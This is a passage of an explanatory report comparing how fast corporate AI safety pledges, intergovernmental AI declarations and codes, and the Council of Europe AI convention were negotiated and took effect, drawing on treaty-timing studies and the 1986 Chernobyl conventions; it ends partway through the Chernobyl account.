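# Speed of corporate AI pledges compared with treaties and intergovernmental soft law

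## What is being compared, and when does a commitment take effect?

Whether it is true that corporate AI pledges took effect in months and treaties in years depends on what counts as taking effect and when one starts counting. The claim is based on cases like the following two. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their AI systems before release, and the promise was to take effect immediately. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, began work on an AI treaty in 2019, and the treaty was still not in force in October 2026.

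### Pledges, soft law and treaties

A corporate pledge is a company's public promise about how it will develop or release AI, and the promise itself carries no legal penalty. In May 2024, for example, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. Each also promises to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if it cannot keep the risks below them.

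A company that breaks such a promise may still be violating other laws. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, a law firm's commentary, argues that the US Federal Trade Commission could enforce public AI commitments under its rules against deceiving consumers. The commission has brought hundreds of similar cases over companies' privacy policies, and most ended in settlements.

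Intergovernmental soft law consists of principles, declarations, codes and recommendations that governments adopt together without making them legally binding. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration on the day the companies' pledge appeared in Seoul. In the copy included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders affirm their dedication to international cooperation on AI. A document's title does not settle its legal status. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that governments often use the word "declaration" to show that they do not intend to be bound, but that the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between the United Kingdom and China was a treaty.

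A treaty is a written agreement between states or international organisations that binds its parties under international law. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), parties must perform a treaty in good faith and cannot use their own domestic law to justify failing to do so. Negotiators adopt a text and governments sign it, but in most large treaties signature does not yet bind them. They consent to be bound later, by ratifying the treaty, which gives them time to win approval at home and pass any laws they need. The treaty starts to bind the parties that have ratified it when it enters into force, which usually requires a minimum number of ratifications. This can take years, and the Vienna Convention itself, adopted in May 1969, did not enter into force until January 1980.

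The AI treaty that the Council of Europe began work on in 2019 is a framework convention meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each party must adopt or maintain measures that keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, and must have an independent body to oversee compliance. The convention applies in full to public authorities, while each party chooses how to deal with private companies. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. The Seoul pledge, by contrast, applies as early as a model's training. The two texts therefore differ in what they cover as well as in how quickly they were produced, and a treaty on the same subject as the Seoul pledge might have taken more or less time than the convention.

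Both Seoul documents came out of a series of summits that began in November 2023, when the British government invited other governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park. The governments there issued the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI poses serious risks. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The meetings have given companies and governments an occasion to announce promises and a deadline for carrying them out. The Seoul signatories, for example, had until the Paris summit to publish their frameworks. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) criticized the series as a spectacle that yields mostly symbolic declarations and voluntary commitments.

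### The pacing problem

The main argument for quick, non-binding rules starts from the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. *The Moral Check* (2026) traces the idea to work by Collingridge in 1980 and by Marchant and colleagues in 2011. It criticizes both laws and corporate compliance schemes for acting only after the event.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that AI develops too fast for any traditional regulatory system, cuts across the remits of many agencies, and raises problems, such as technological unemployment, that belong to no agency. Governments also hesitate to hold back an industry in which they compete with each other. He concluded that binding rules will be patchy and late, so soft law has to fill the gap. Any organisation can adopt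 soft law, revise it quickly, try several versions at once and apply it across borders. He called it a second-best solution that is often "the only game in town". In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he used nanotechnology to warn against waiting for binding law. Fifteen years after he heard people insist that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, the United States still had no law specific to it.

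Legal scholars had described the same trade-off for agreements between states. According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), softer agreements are easier to negotiate and quicker to conclude, but their main weakness is that they create less pressure to comply.

Marchant's own data show how serious that weakness can be. He and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Their Brookings article, *How soft law is used in AI governance*, adds that the programmes dated from 2001 to 2019 and that the public sector created 36% of them. The finding therefore covers government guidelines and industry standards as well as company pledges, and it predates the frontier AI pledges of 2023 and 2024. It also describes whether programmes had such mechanisms,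 which does not establish whether they kept their promises.

Marchant still preferred soft law because outsiders can enforce it indirectly. Leading journals refuse stem cell papers whose authors cannot show that they followed the agreed research standards, and insurers can refuse to cover firms that ignore guidelines. But he conceded that AI is a hard case, because guidelines work best where companies gain by following them, and some AI guidelines would cost companies money. This matters a great deal for frontier AI, since the most demanding clause of the Seoul pledge would have a company give up a model it had paid to develop.

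*Regulatory Markets* (2023) cites his and Gutierrez's 2021 prediction that soft law would remain the dominant form of AI governance for the foreseeable future. The prediction has proved partly right, but the European Union passed its AI Act, a broad and binding law, in 2024.

Critics reply that a pledge has not taken effect in the way a law has if its maker can withdraw it at will. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford gave the example of Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. He also saw uses for pledges, including that courts may look to common industry practice when deciding whether a company was negligent. Csernatoni described non-binding texts such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as "good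 intentions without teeth".

The critics object to the same flexibility that Marchant counts as an advantage. A company can revise or drop its pledge quickly because it needs nobody's consent. Under the Seoul text, the companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that they explain the changes in public. Treaties are less permanent than the criticism implies, since any party may leave the Council of Europe convention on about three months' notice. Until it has left, however, the party is still bound and cannot soften the terms on its own, because every party must accept an amendment.

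### What "take effect" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for at least six different events.

| Event | Corporate pledge | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Text agreed | The companies settle the wording, usually in private | The negotiating states adopt the text |
| Text signed | The companies put their names to it, usually on the day it becomes public | Governments sign, in most cases without yet being bound |
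| Obligation in force | No legal equivalent; the promise stands from its announcement for as long as the company upholds it | Enough signatories have ratified and any waiting period is over |
| Required act done | The company publishes the framework or runs the test it promised | The party passes the measures, sets up the oversight body or files the report |
| Behaviour changed | The company develops or releases models differently from how it would have without the pledge | Public authorities and companies act differently from how they would have without the treaty |
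| Risk reduced | Harm becomes less likely or less severe as a result | Harm becomes less likely or less severe as a result |

Compliance means doing what the instrument says, so it belongs to the row on required acts. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour or risk that the instrument caused. It belongs to the last two rows and is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the pledge or treaty.

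Parties can comply fully with a commitment even when it has no effect. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that leading developers would publish safety frameworks "unless they have already done so". A company that already had a framework could meet that part of the pledge without changing anything. Similarly, when the European Union ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, a law it had passed two years earlier. Conversely, a company that publishes its framework late but tests its models more thoroughly because of the pledge has not complied, but has still reduced some risk.

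Whether the Seoul pledge or the Council of Europe convention came first depends on whether the convention is dated by its adoption or its opening for signature. The Council of Europe adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, four days before the companies' pledge appeared. The convention opened for signature that September, three and a half months after the pledge.

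The gap in speed between pledges and the Council of Europe's AI convention is wide at entry into force. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member state. But a pledge never enters into force, so a comparison at this step compares a legal event with a press announcement. Even archivists have trouble deciding when a pledge takes effect. AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents, lists the 2023 White House pledge as "enacted" on the day it was announced. It lists the Seoul pledge, a promise of the same kind, as proposed but not yet enacted, though a second editor had not yet checked that entry.

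The pledge is most clearly faster than the convention in how soon it requires action. The companies' frameworks were due less than nine months after the announcement. The convention gives each party two years from becoming a party to report on its measures, and that period has not begun because no one can become a party until the treaty is in force. A deadline does not guarantee that companies will comply, however. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* noted that four developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but that three had reportedly not given the British government's testers the agreed access by late April 2024.

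The companies made the White House pledge "immediately" and intended it to remain "in effect" until regulations on the same issues came into force, according to Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023). But the clauses that mention particular models cover only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they applied to no released model on the day of the announcement.

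### When to start the clock

Lead time is the time between two stated events in the life of an instrument, and the choice of starting event can distort a comparison as badly as the choice of final event. A treaty has a public record from its first committee onward. The Council of Europe dates its work to 2019, when it asked a committee to study whether an AI convention was feasible. A different committee took over in 2022 to draft and negotiate the text. Companies and officials draft pledges in private, and the public record often begins on the day they finish. Counting the treaty from 2019 and a pledge from its announcement therefore includes all of the treaty's preparatory meetings but none of the pledge's.

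The White House pledge also had a preparatory stage. According to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the president and vice president met the heads of four of the companies in May 2023, a further meeting on cybersecurity followed, and the administration consulted twenty other governments before the announcement on 21 July. If the treaty's feasibility study counts as preparation, the AI principles that Google, Microsoft and other companies had published by 2018 arguably count too.

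A fairer comparison measures both from the start of drafting or talks to the agreed text. The convention took roughly two years, from 2022 to May 2024. The White House pledge took at least two months, from the May meeting to the July announcement. The pledge was still much quicker, by a little under two years. Counting the convention from its first committee to October 2026, and the pledge from its own announcement, would give a difference of seven years.

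## How long did each AI instrument take?

The gap of nearly two years between the White House pledge and the Council of Europe convention is only one comparison, so the table below gives the dates for nine texts: three corporate pledges, five pieces of intergovernmental soft law and one treaty. "Start of talks" means the first public step towards the text. The Seoul and New Delhi pledges had no such step.

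| Instrument | Kind | Start of talks | Text adopted | First obligation due | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Pledge | 4 May 2023: meeting with four chief executives | 21 July 2023 | At once, but no task has a date | 16 companies have signed |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | Pledge | Not public | 21 May 2024 | 10 February 2025: publish a safety framework | 20 organisations have signed |
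| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Pledge | Not public | 19 February 2026 | 2027 summit: publish data on AI use | Deadline still ahead |
| OECD AI Principles | Soft law | September 2018: expert group first meets | 22 May 2019 | No dated task | Revised in May 2024 |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Soft law | November 2019: member states order a draft | 23 November 2021 | No dated task | Stands as adopted |
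| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Soft law | May 2023: G7 leaders launch the process | 30 October 2023 | No dated task; voluntary reporting opened in February 2025 | Second version of the reporting framework in preparation |
| Bletchley Declaration | Soft law | 7 June 2023: UK announces the summit | 1 November 2023 | No dated task | Three more summits held, next in 2027 |
| UN Global Digital Compact | Soft law | September 2021: Secretary-General proposes it | 22 September 2024 | Set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Panel appointed in February 2026; first Dialogue planned for July 2026 |
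| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | September 2019: preparatory committee; April 2022: negotiations | 17 May 2024 | First report, two years after becoming a party | 21 signatories, one ratification, not in force on 23 October 2026 |

### What the companies promised and by when

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies pledged to have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would guard the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that make a model work, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on the abilities and limits of each significant new model, and study the technology's risks to society. The eighth commitment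 was to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The red-teaming commitment is the most detailed. Where relevant, companies would assess whether a model makes it easier to develop biological or chemical weapons, helps users find and exploit software flaws, can control physical systems or can copy itself. But none of the eight commitments has a deadline. The public reports, for example, are due only when a company releases a significant new model powerful enough for the pledge to cover.

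The White House commitments changed within eight weeks in how powerful a model had to be for some clauses to apply. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two versions. In July, the clauses about particular models covered only those more powerful than every model then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. By September, they covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. The change mattered for the eight companies that joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Some of them might never have built a model stronger than GPT-4, in which case the July clauses would never have applied to them.

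Apple signed the 2023 commitments in July 2024, a year after Google and the other six original signatories. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges set a deadline for showing results, such as a public report due six months after signing.

The Seoul pledge did include a date. Its opening section repeats all eight White House commitments in shortened form, and the new text follows in eight numbered paragraphs. In the copy kept by AGORA, companies promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They promise to set risk thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. They also promise to assign staff and resources to the work and to explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public have in judging it.

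The deadline for the companies' safety frameworks was 10 February 2025, 265 days after the announcement, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Later signatories had less time. The UK government last added organisations to its list of signatories on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute put the total number of signatories at 20, up from 16 in Seoul.

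India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi commitments on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he promised "two significant commitments" and then read out four, three of which were versions of the same one. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI among the signatories.

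The first New Delhi commitment is to publish statistics on how people use AI, drawn from anonymised and aggregated data, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and skills. Companies could do this directly or through international collaborations, according to Kumar's *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (2026). The second is to improve how AI systems are tested in under-represented languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) adds that companies and governments would build test data together, with flexibility over tools and methods.

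Neither commitment contains a risk threshold or a promise to hold back a model. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. He complained that participants had discussed issues in the corridors, from child safety to loss of control, that never reached the official outcome.

The minister's speech contained no deadline. *The Big Picture*, a review by the consultancy The Asia Group, reports that companies agreed to publish their usage data by the next AI summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. The hosts had not set a date when IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* appeared, but there was speculation about July. A July summit would give the companies about 17 months, almost twice as long as the Seoul signatories had for a more demanding task.

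Even a short deadline does not show that a pledge prompted quick action, because the company may have already started the work. Anthropic lists its research on AI and the economy under the New Delhi commitments, but it launched the main project, the Anthropic Economic Index, in February 2025, a year before the pledge. It also published its first safety framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments called for one.

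### Declarations, principles and codes

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, took about eight months to produce its AI Principles. An expert group it convened first met in September 2018, and its member governments adopted the principles in May 2019. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026) describes them as the first AI-specific agreement secured by any intergovernmental body. In 2021, the OECD published a review of how countries were carrying them out.

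UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, took three times as long as the OECD. Its member states asked for a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2019 and adopted it two years later. UNESCO has more than 190 members, about five times as many as the OECD.

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, was faster than either. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and issued a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October, a little over five months later. Governments wrote the code for companies to follow, so it has features of both soft law and a pledge. The OECD's standard framework for companies to report what they had done under the code took longer. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), it came out at the Paris summit, 15 months after the code. By March 2026, work on a second version was under way.

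The Bletchley Declaration came two days after the Hiroshima code. The UK had announced the summit on 7 June 2023, so the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a text in less than five months.

At later summits, governments and companies worked to the same timetable. In Seoul, ministers followed the leaders' declaration with a statement on 22 May in which 27 countries and the EU aimed to identify the point at which a model's abilities could pose severe risks. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The companies had roughly the same deadline on a closely related subject, although the governments expressed theirs as an ambition.

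In New Delhi, the companies finished two days before the governments. The governments' declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), gives 19 February as the date of the gathering, but Nolan reported that the declaration was not released until late on Saturday, 21 February. She counted 88 countries and international organisations behind it, and DGA Group counted 89. Such wide agreement required concessions. Negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", and the final text omits the word "inclusivity", a central theme of the Indian prime minister's speech.

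The UN was the slowest of the soft-law bodies. Its Secretary-General proposed a Global Digital Compact in September 2021, and the General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024. Consultations took up most of those three years, since the first full draft came out only in April 2024. The compact covers much more than AI, but it includes a decision to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance.

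Carrying out that decision took almost as long as writing some of the other texts. In a statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), participants at the Paris summit again promised to start both bodies. The General Assembly created them in August 2025, eleven months after the compact, and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The UN planned the first Dialogue for July 2026. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) looked to that meeting to determine whether the New Delhi principles would become enforceable global standards. That was a lot to expect, because the panel only advises, the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and neither can make binding rules.

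### The convention's path to entry into force

The Council of Europe spent longer preparing to negotiate its treaty than negotiating it. The preparatory committee, set up in September 2019, finished its feasibility study in December 2020 and its proposals for the treaty's contents a year later. The negotiating committee first met in April 2022 and completed a draft in March 2024. Ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and the convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

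Ten of the 21 signatories signed on that first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. The other eleven signed later, the last being Albania on 15 June 2026. These dates come from the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and the Council of Europe (2026) gives the same total. Treaties also have ceremonial deadlines. Canada and Japan signed on the last day of the Paris summit, and the EU ratified at a meeting of the Council of Europe's ministers in Moldova on 15 May 2026, two days before the second anniversary of the text's adoption.

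The treaty record of 23 October 2026 lists only one ratification, the EU's, but any ratification from the weeks just before that date might be missing. The change log in the Dutch government's treaty database shows that each new signature took between four days and a month to appear, and the EU's ratification took 19 days.

The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. The fourth could be another member state or a non-member country such as Japan or Canada.

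Fifteen of the 21 signatories are Council of Europe member states. The EU's 27 countries make up more than half of the Council's 46 members, but none has signed separately. Unless one of them does, the three necessary ratifications have to come from the other 19 members. All of those have signed except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey.

The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which begins with the fifth qualifying ratification. If that ratification came on any day in January 2027, the three months would end in April and the convention would enter into force on 1 May. The wait is therefore always between three and four months.

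This rule also limits how soon the convention could have taken effect. If four more signatories had ratified it in the last week of October 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 February 2027, more than two years and eight months after its adoption. Until the convention enters into force, signatories have only a general duty under the law of treaties not to defeat its purpose.

The convention's first task with a deadline is a report, due two years after a party joins. If the convention entered into force on 1 May 2027, the EU's report would be due by 1 May 2029, almost five years after the text was adopted. The duties to protect human rights would bind the EU from the first day, however, so measuring to the report's deadline overstates how long the convention would take to have legal effect.

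### Where "months against years" holds

The lead times below run from the start of talks, as listed in the first table, or from the end of the previous summit if the talks were private.

| Instrument | Start of talks to agreed text | Agreed text to first dated act |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 11 weeks | No date set |
| Bletchley Declaration | Just under 5 months | No date set |
| Hiroshima code | Just over 5 months | 15 months, to the launch of reporting |
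| Seoul pledge | About 6½ months, if talks began after Bletchley | Just under 9 months |
| OECD AI Principles | 8 months | No date set |
| New Delhi pledge | About 12 months, if talks began after Paris | About 17 months, if the summit is in July 2027 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | 2 years | No date set |
| Council of Europe convention | 2 years and 1 month of negotiation; 4 years and 8 months with preparation | Almost 5 years, if in force on 1 May 2027 |
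| Global Digital Compact | 3 years; under 6 months from the first full draft | 11 months, to the creation of the panel and Dialogue |

If we count only the time taken to agree a text, the slogan fits the convention and the pledges but is not much use for soft law. The G7 and Bletchley governments each took about five months, less than three months longer than the White House and its seven companies, and they may have been quicker than the Seoul signatories. The OECD was also quick, and finished its principles four years before the first of these pledges. The figures for Seoul and New Delhi are rough because they count from the end of the previous summit, and the companies may have started talking earlier or much later than that.

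The convention's negotiators took about as long as UNESCO took over a nonbinding text, and less time than the UN took over the compact, so the convention was not unusually slow at this stage either. It is the slowest of the nine if the preparatory committee's time is included, but there is no public record of comparable work on the pledges.

The large difference comes after the text is finished, because the convention needs ratifications before it takes effect and a pledge or declaration does not. If the convention entered into force on 1 May 2027, it would have taken 25 months to negotiate and almost 36 more to become binding.

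Measured by the time allowed for the first dated act, only the Seoul pledge clearly supports the claim that companies commit themselves to act within months. Its signatories had just under nine months to publish a framework, compared with almost five years for the EU's first report in the example above. The White House pledge took less time to agree, but it set no date by which a company had to show anything. The New Delhi signatories will probably have well over a year. Most of the texts that governments agreed quickly contain no dated task, so they match the pledges on speed of agreement but lack a deadline like the one that made the Seoul pledge easy to check.

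## Why are pledges quicker than treaties, and can treaties be made in months?

A company can make a pledge as soon as its managers agree. A government that wants a treaty has to reach agreement with other governments and then, in most countries, win approval at home. These extra steps account for most of the difference in speed, but treaties can still be made in months. In 1986, governments agreed two binding conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster, and the first was in force a month later. But those conventions required little of the states that joined them, and only some of the conditions that made them possible hold for AI.

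### Why governments choose informal agreements

In *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson argued that governments often avoid treaties on purpose. An informal agreement lets them avoid a visible national pledge and the political obstacles of ratification. They can reach it quickly and quietly, and change or renounce it later. Governments also use such agreements for major matters, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to settle the Cuban missile crisis.

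Informal agreements also require less foresight. Treaty negotiators try to provide for whatever might happen, because renegotiating a treaty is slow and usually impractical. Parties to an informal agreement can leave gaps and adjust as they go. Lipson's full article, reprinted in *International Law and International Relations*, gives examples of such promises being kept and broken. SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, was never ratified, yet both superpowers kept within its limits on certain weapons for years, even during Ronald Reagan's military build-up. European central banks had a tacit understanding that they would not exchange their large dollar holdings for gold, but when Germany and France abandoned it, the post-war system of fixed exchange rates collapsed.

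In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) treated the difference between hard and soft law as a matter of degree. Hard law is precise, legally binding, and gives a third party such as a court the power to interpret and apply it. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. They argued that soft law is easier to achieve, takes less sovereignty from governments and helps them cope with uncertainty. The Council of Europe's AI convention binds its parties, but by this measure it is softer than the word "treaty" suggests, because it creates no court and lets each party decide how to deal with private companies.

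In slides published by the Council of Europe, the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway says that the harder it is to make a binding agreement, the more reason officials have to use a non-binding one. She adds that non-binding agreements may be better suited to fast-moving technology.

These scholars wrote mainly about states, but their reasoning applies even more strongly to companies. A chief executive can commit a company without a legislative vote and without waiting for other signatories. Each of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul pledge made its own promise, which would have stood even if the other fifteen had refused.

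### What slows a treaty down

Each additional party to a treaty is another government that can hold out for changes. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that talks took an average of 28 months from announcement to deal. Talks took longer when more countries took part and when those countries came from different regions. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner.

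Moser and Rose estimated how likely unfinished talks were to conclude at any given moment. Their coefficients imply that doubling the number of countries lowers that likelihood by about 36%, and that including countries from more than one region halves it. Their sample contains only agreements that governments eventually signed, so 28 months is probably too optimistic for a government about to start talks that might fail.

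Global trade talks also became slower as more countries joined, though less consistently. In 1947, 23 countries took six months to agree on cuts to 45,000 tariffs, whereas the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, took 123 countries 91 months. But a round that ended in 1956 took 26 countries 16 months, more than twice as long as an earlier round with 38 countries. The later rounds also covered much more than tariffs, so the number of countries cannot explain the whole increase in negotiating time.

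Many governments agreed quickly on AI at Bletchley, but the text was vague. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which 57 states and the EU negotiated, took slightly less time than the average trade agreement in Moser and Rose's sample.

Precise wording takes time because negotiators have to settle disagreements that vaguer wording would leave open. The Seoul companies promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", so they did not have to agree on when an assessment was appropriate. Even after a deal, lawyers have to turn it into a contract, which Moser and Rose noted is partly why leaders often announce trade agreements several weeks or months before signing them. Precision is less of an obstacle when a treaty covers one narrow task, such as listing what a government must report after an accident.

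Making a text legally binding increases the risk for governments, since one that breaks it can face legal claims from other parties. But binding rules can be made quickly. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to freeze terrorists' assets and make financing terrorism a crime. Nobody had to ratify the order, because the members had already accepted the Council's authority when they joined the UN. Obtaining that consent is usually what takes years. The same route would be difficult for AI, because the United States and China can each veto a resolution.

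Domestic ratification can delay even a treaty between two countries. In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2011) examined more than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties, which protect companies that invest abroad. In about half the cases, both countries ratified within two years of signing. But at the end of 2005, a quarter of all signed investment treaties, more than 600, were still not in force. Japan had brought all 15 of its treaties into force, while Brazil had signed 14 in the 1990s and ratified none.

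Haftel and Thompson found that ratification took longer where the law set higher hurdles, such as approval by two chambers or a supermajority. Political opposition to the executive delayed ratification only under some conditions. Countries with open and predictable political systems ratified sooner, probably because their negotiators could tell in advance what their legislatures would accept. Negotiators told the researchers that they did not start talks on treaties they expected to fail, and the failures usually surprised them.

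Depth is how far an agreement requires its signatories to depart from what they would have done anyway. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* measured it by counting the provisions in trade agreements that go beyond the rules of the World Trade Organization. Agreements with more of these provisions took significantly longer to negotiate and to ratify. Speed is therefore a poor measure of success, because an agreement can be quick to conclude when it requires little of its signatories.

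The causes often occur together, and no study has separated them for AI. But by October 2026, ratifying the Council of Europe convention had already taken longer than negotiating it, and pledges don't need to be ratified.

### The price of a quick promise

Promises made without a legislature's approval can usually be withdrawn without it. Lipson warned that informal agreements are "more easily abandoned". A government that avoids a ratification debate also loses the chance to gauge domestic support for the agreement and to organise the groups that would later defend it.

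The Paris climate agreement, for example, is a treaty under international law, but American presidents have joined and left it without a vote in Congress. Barack Obama joined in 2016 without submitting it to the Senate. Donald Trump took the United States out in November 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026.

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, found that American agreements the Senate approved as treaties, by a two-thirds majority, lasted longer than those Congress approved through ordinary legislation. This supports the trade-off between ease and durability, but only indirectly, because both kinds of agreement go through Congress and a president may choose the harder route for promises that were likely to last anyway.

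A legislature's approval doesn't guarantee that a promise will last, either. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without a Senate vote. That treaty required six months' notice, and the Paris Agreement requires a year. A company can drop a pledge on the day it announces the decision, unless the pledge promises notice. Treaties have a modest advantage here because other parties get a warning and some time to respond.

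### How long treaties usually take

The studies below measure different stages, so their figures cannot be added together to give one standard lead time.

| Source | Sample | Period measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moser and Rose | 88 regional trade agreements, 1988–2009 | Announcement of talks to deal | 28 months on average |
| Haftel and Thompson | Over 2,500 bilateral investment treaties | Signature to ratification by both countries | About half within two years |
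| Korula | 61 environmental treaties, 31 European parties, 1972–1992 | Adoption to entry into force for each party | 4.2 years on average |
| KEI, with two dates corrected | 19 treaties mainly on subjects other than intellectual property | Agreement to first entry into force | 2.9 years on average; median 1.8 |

Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, found that European countries took an average of 2.5 years to accept treaties about the atmosphere, but 5.2 years to accept those on river and marine pollution. She suggested that media coverage, campaigning and scientific advice had sped up the atmospheric treaties. An earlier study she cites, of 33 international environmental agreements over seven decades, found an average of 5.8 years. Both studies left out treaties that had not yet entered into force, which makes the averages too low.

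The list compiled by KEI, an advocacy group that works on intellectual property, gives shorter times because it measures only until a treaty first binds anyone. Korula measured until the treaty bound each country in her sample. KEI's published average for treaties on other subjects is 3.4 years, but its list has the Mine Ban Treaty entering into force ten years too late and the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime about six months too early. The figures in the table use the correct dates.

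As of late October 2026, the earliest the AI convention could enter into force was 1 February 2027. Even that would make it slower than 14 of the 19 treaties on KEI's list. The cybercrime convention is a closer comparison, because the same organisation produced it and it also needed five ratifications, including three from member states. It entered into force two years and seven months after opening for signature. The AI convention would take the same time if it entered into force in April 2027.

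Most of these samples are weak evidence of how quickly governments could act if they were determined to, because their averages combine urgent treaties with many that no government was in a hurry to finish. Gilligan and Simonelli's *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, for example, has data on 170 multilateral agreements, including the length of the talks and the number of states involved.

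### Chernobyl: two conventions in five months

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusually high radiation. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish officials demanded an explanation, and then played down the damage. Soviet authorities initially evacuated about 116,000 people. Fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany and contaminated farmland. No general treaty required the Soviet government to warn its neighbours.

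Governments on both sides of the Cold War soon called for new rules. G7 leaders meeting in Tokyo urged a convention on 5 May, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international warning system on 14 May. A week later, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the UN, ordered work on two conventions, one to require states to report accidents and the other to organise emergency help.

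Government experts met at the agency's headquarters in Vienna on 21 July and finished both drafts by 15 August. They could use IAEA guidelines on emergency assistance, published in 1984, and on reporting cross-border releases, published in 1985. The guidelines had settled much of the technical content, although they were not binding and the Soviet Union had not given prompt warning in April. The experts completed the drafts before the Soviet government presented its full account of the accident on 25 August.

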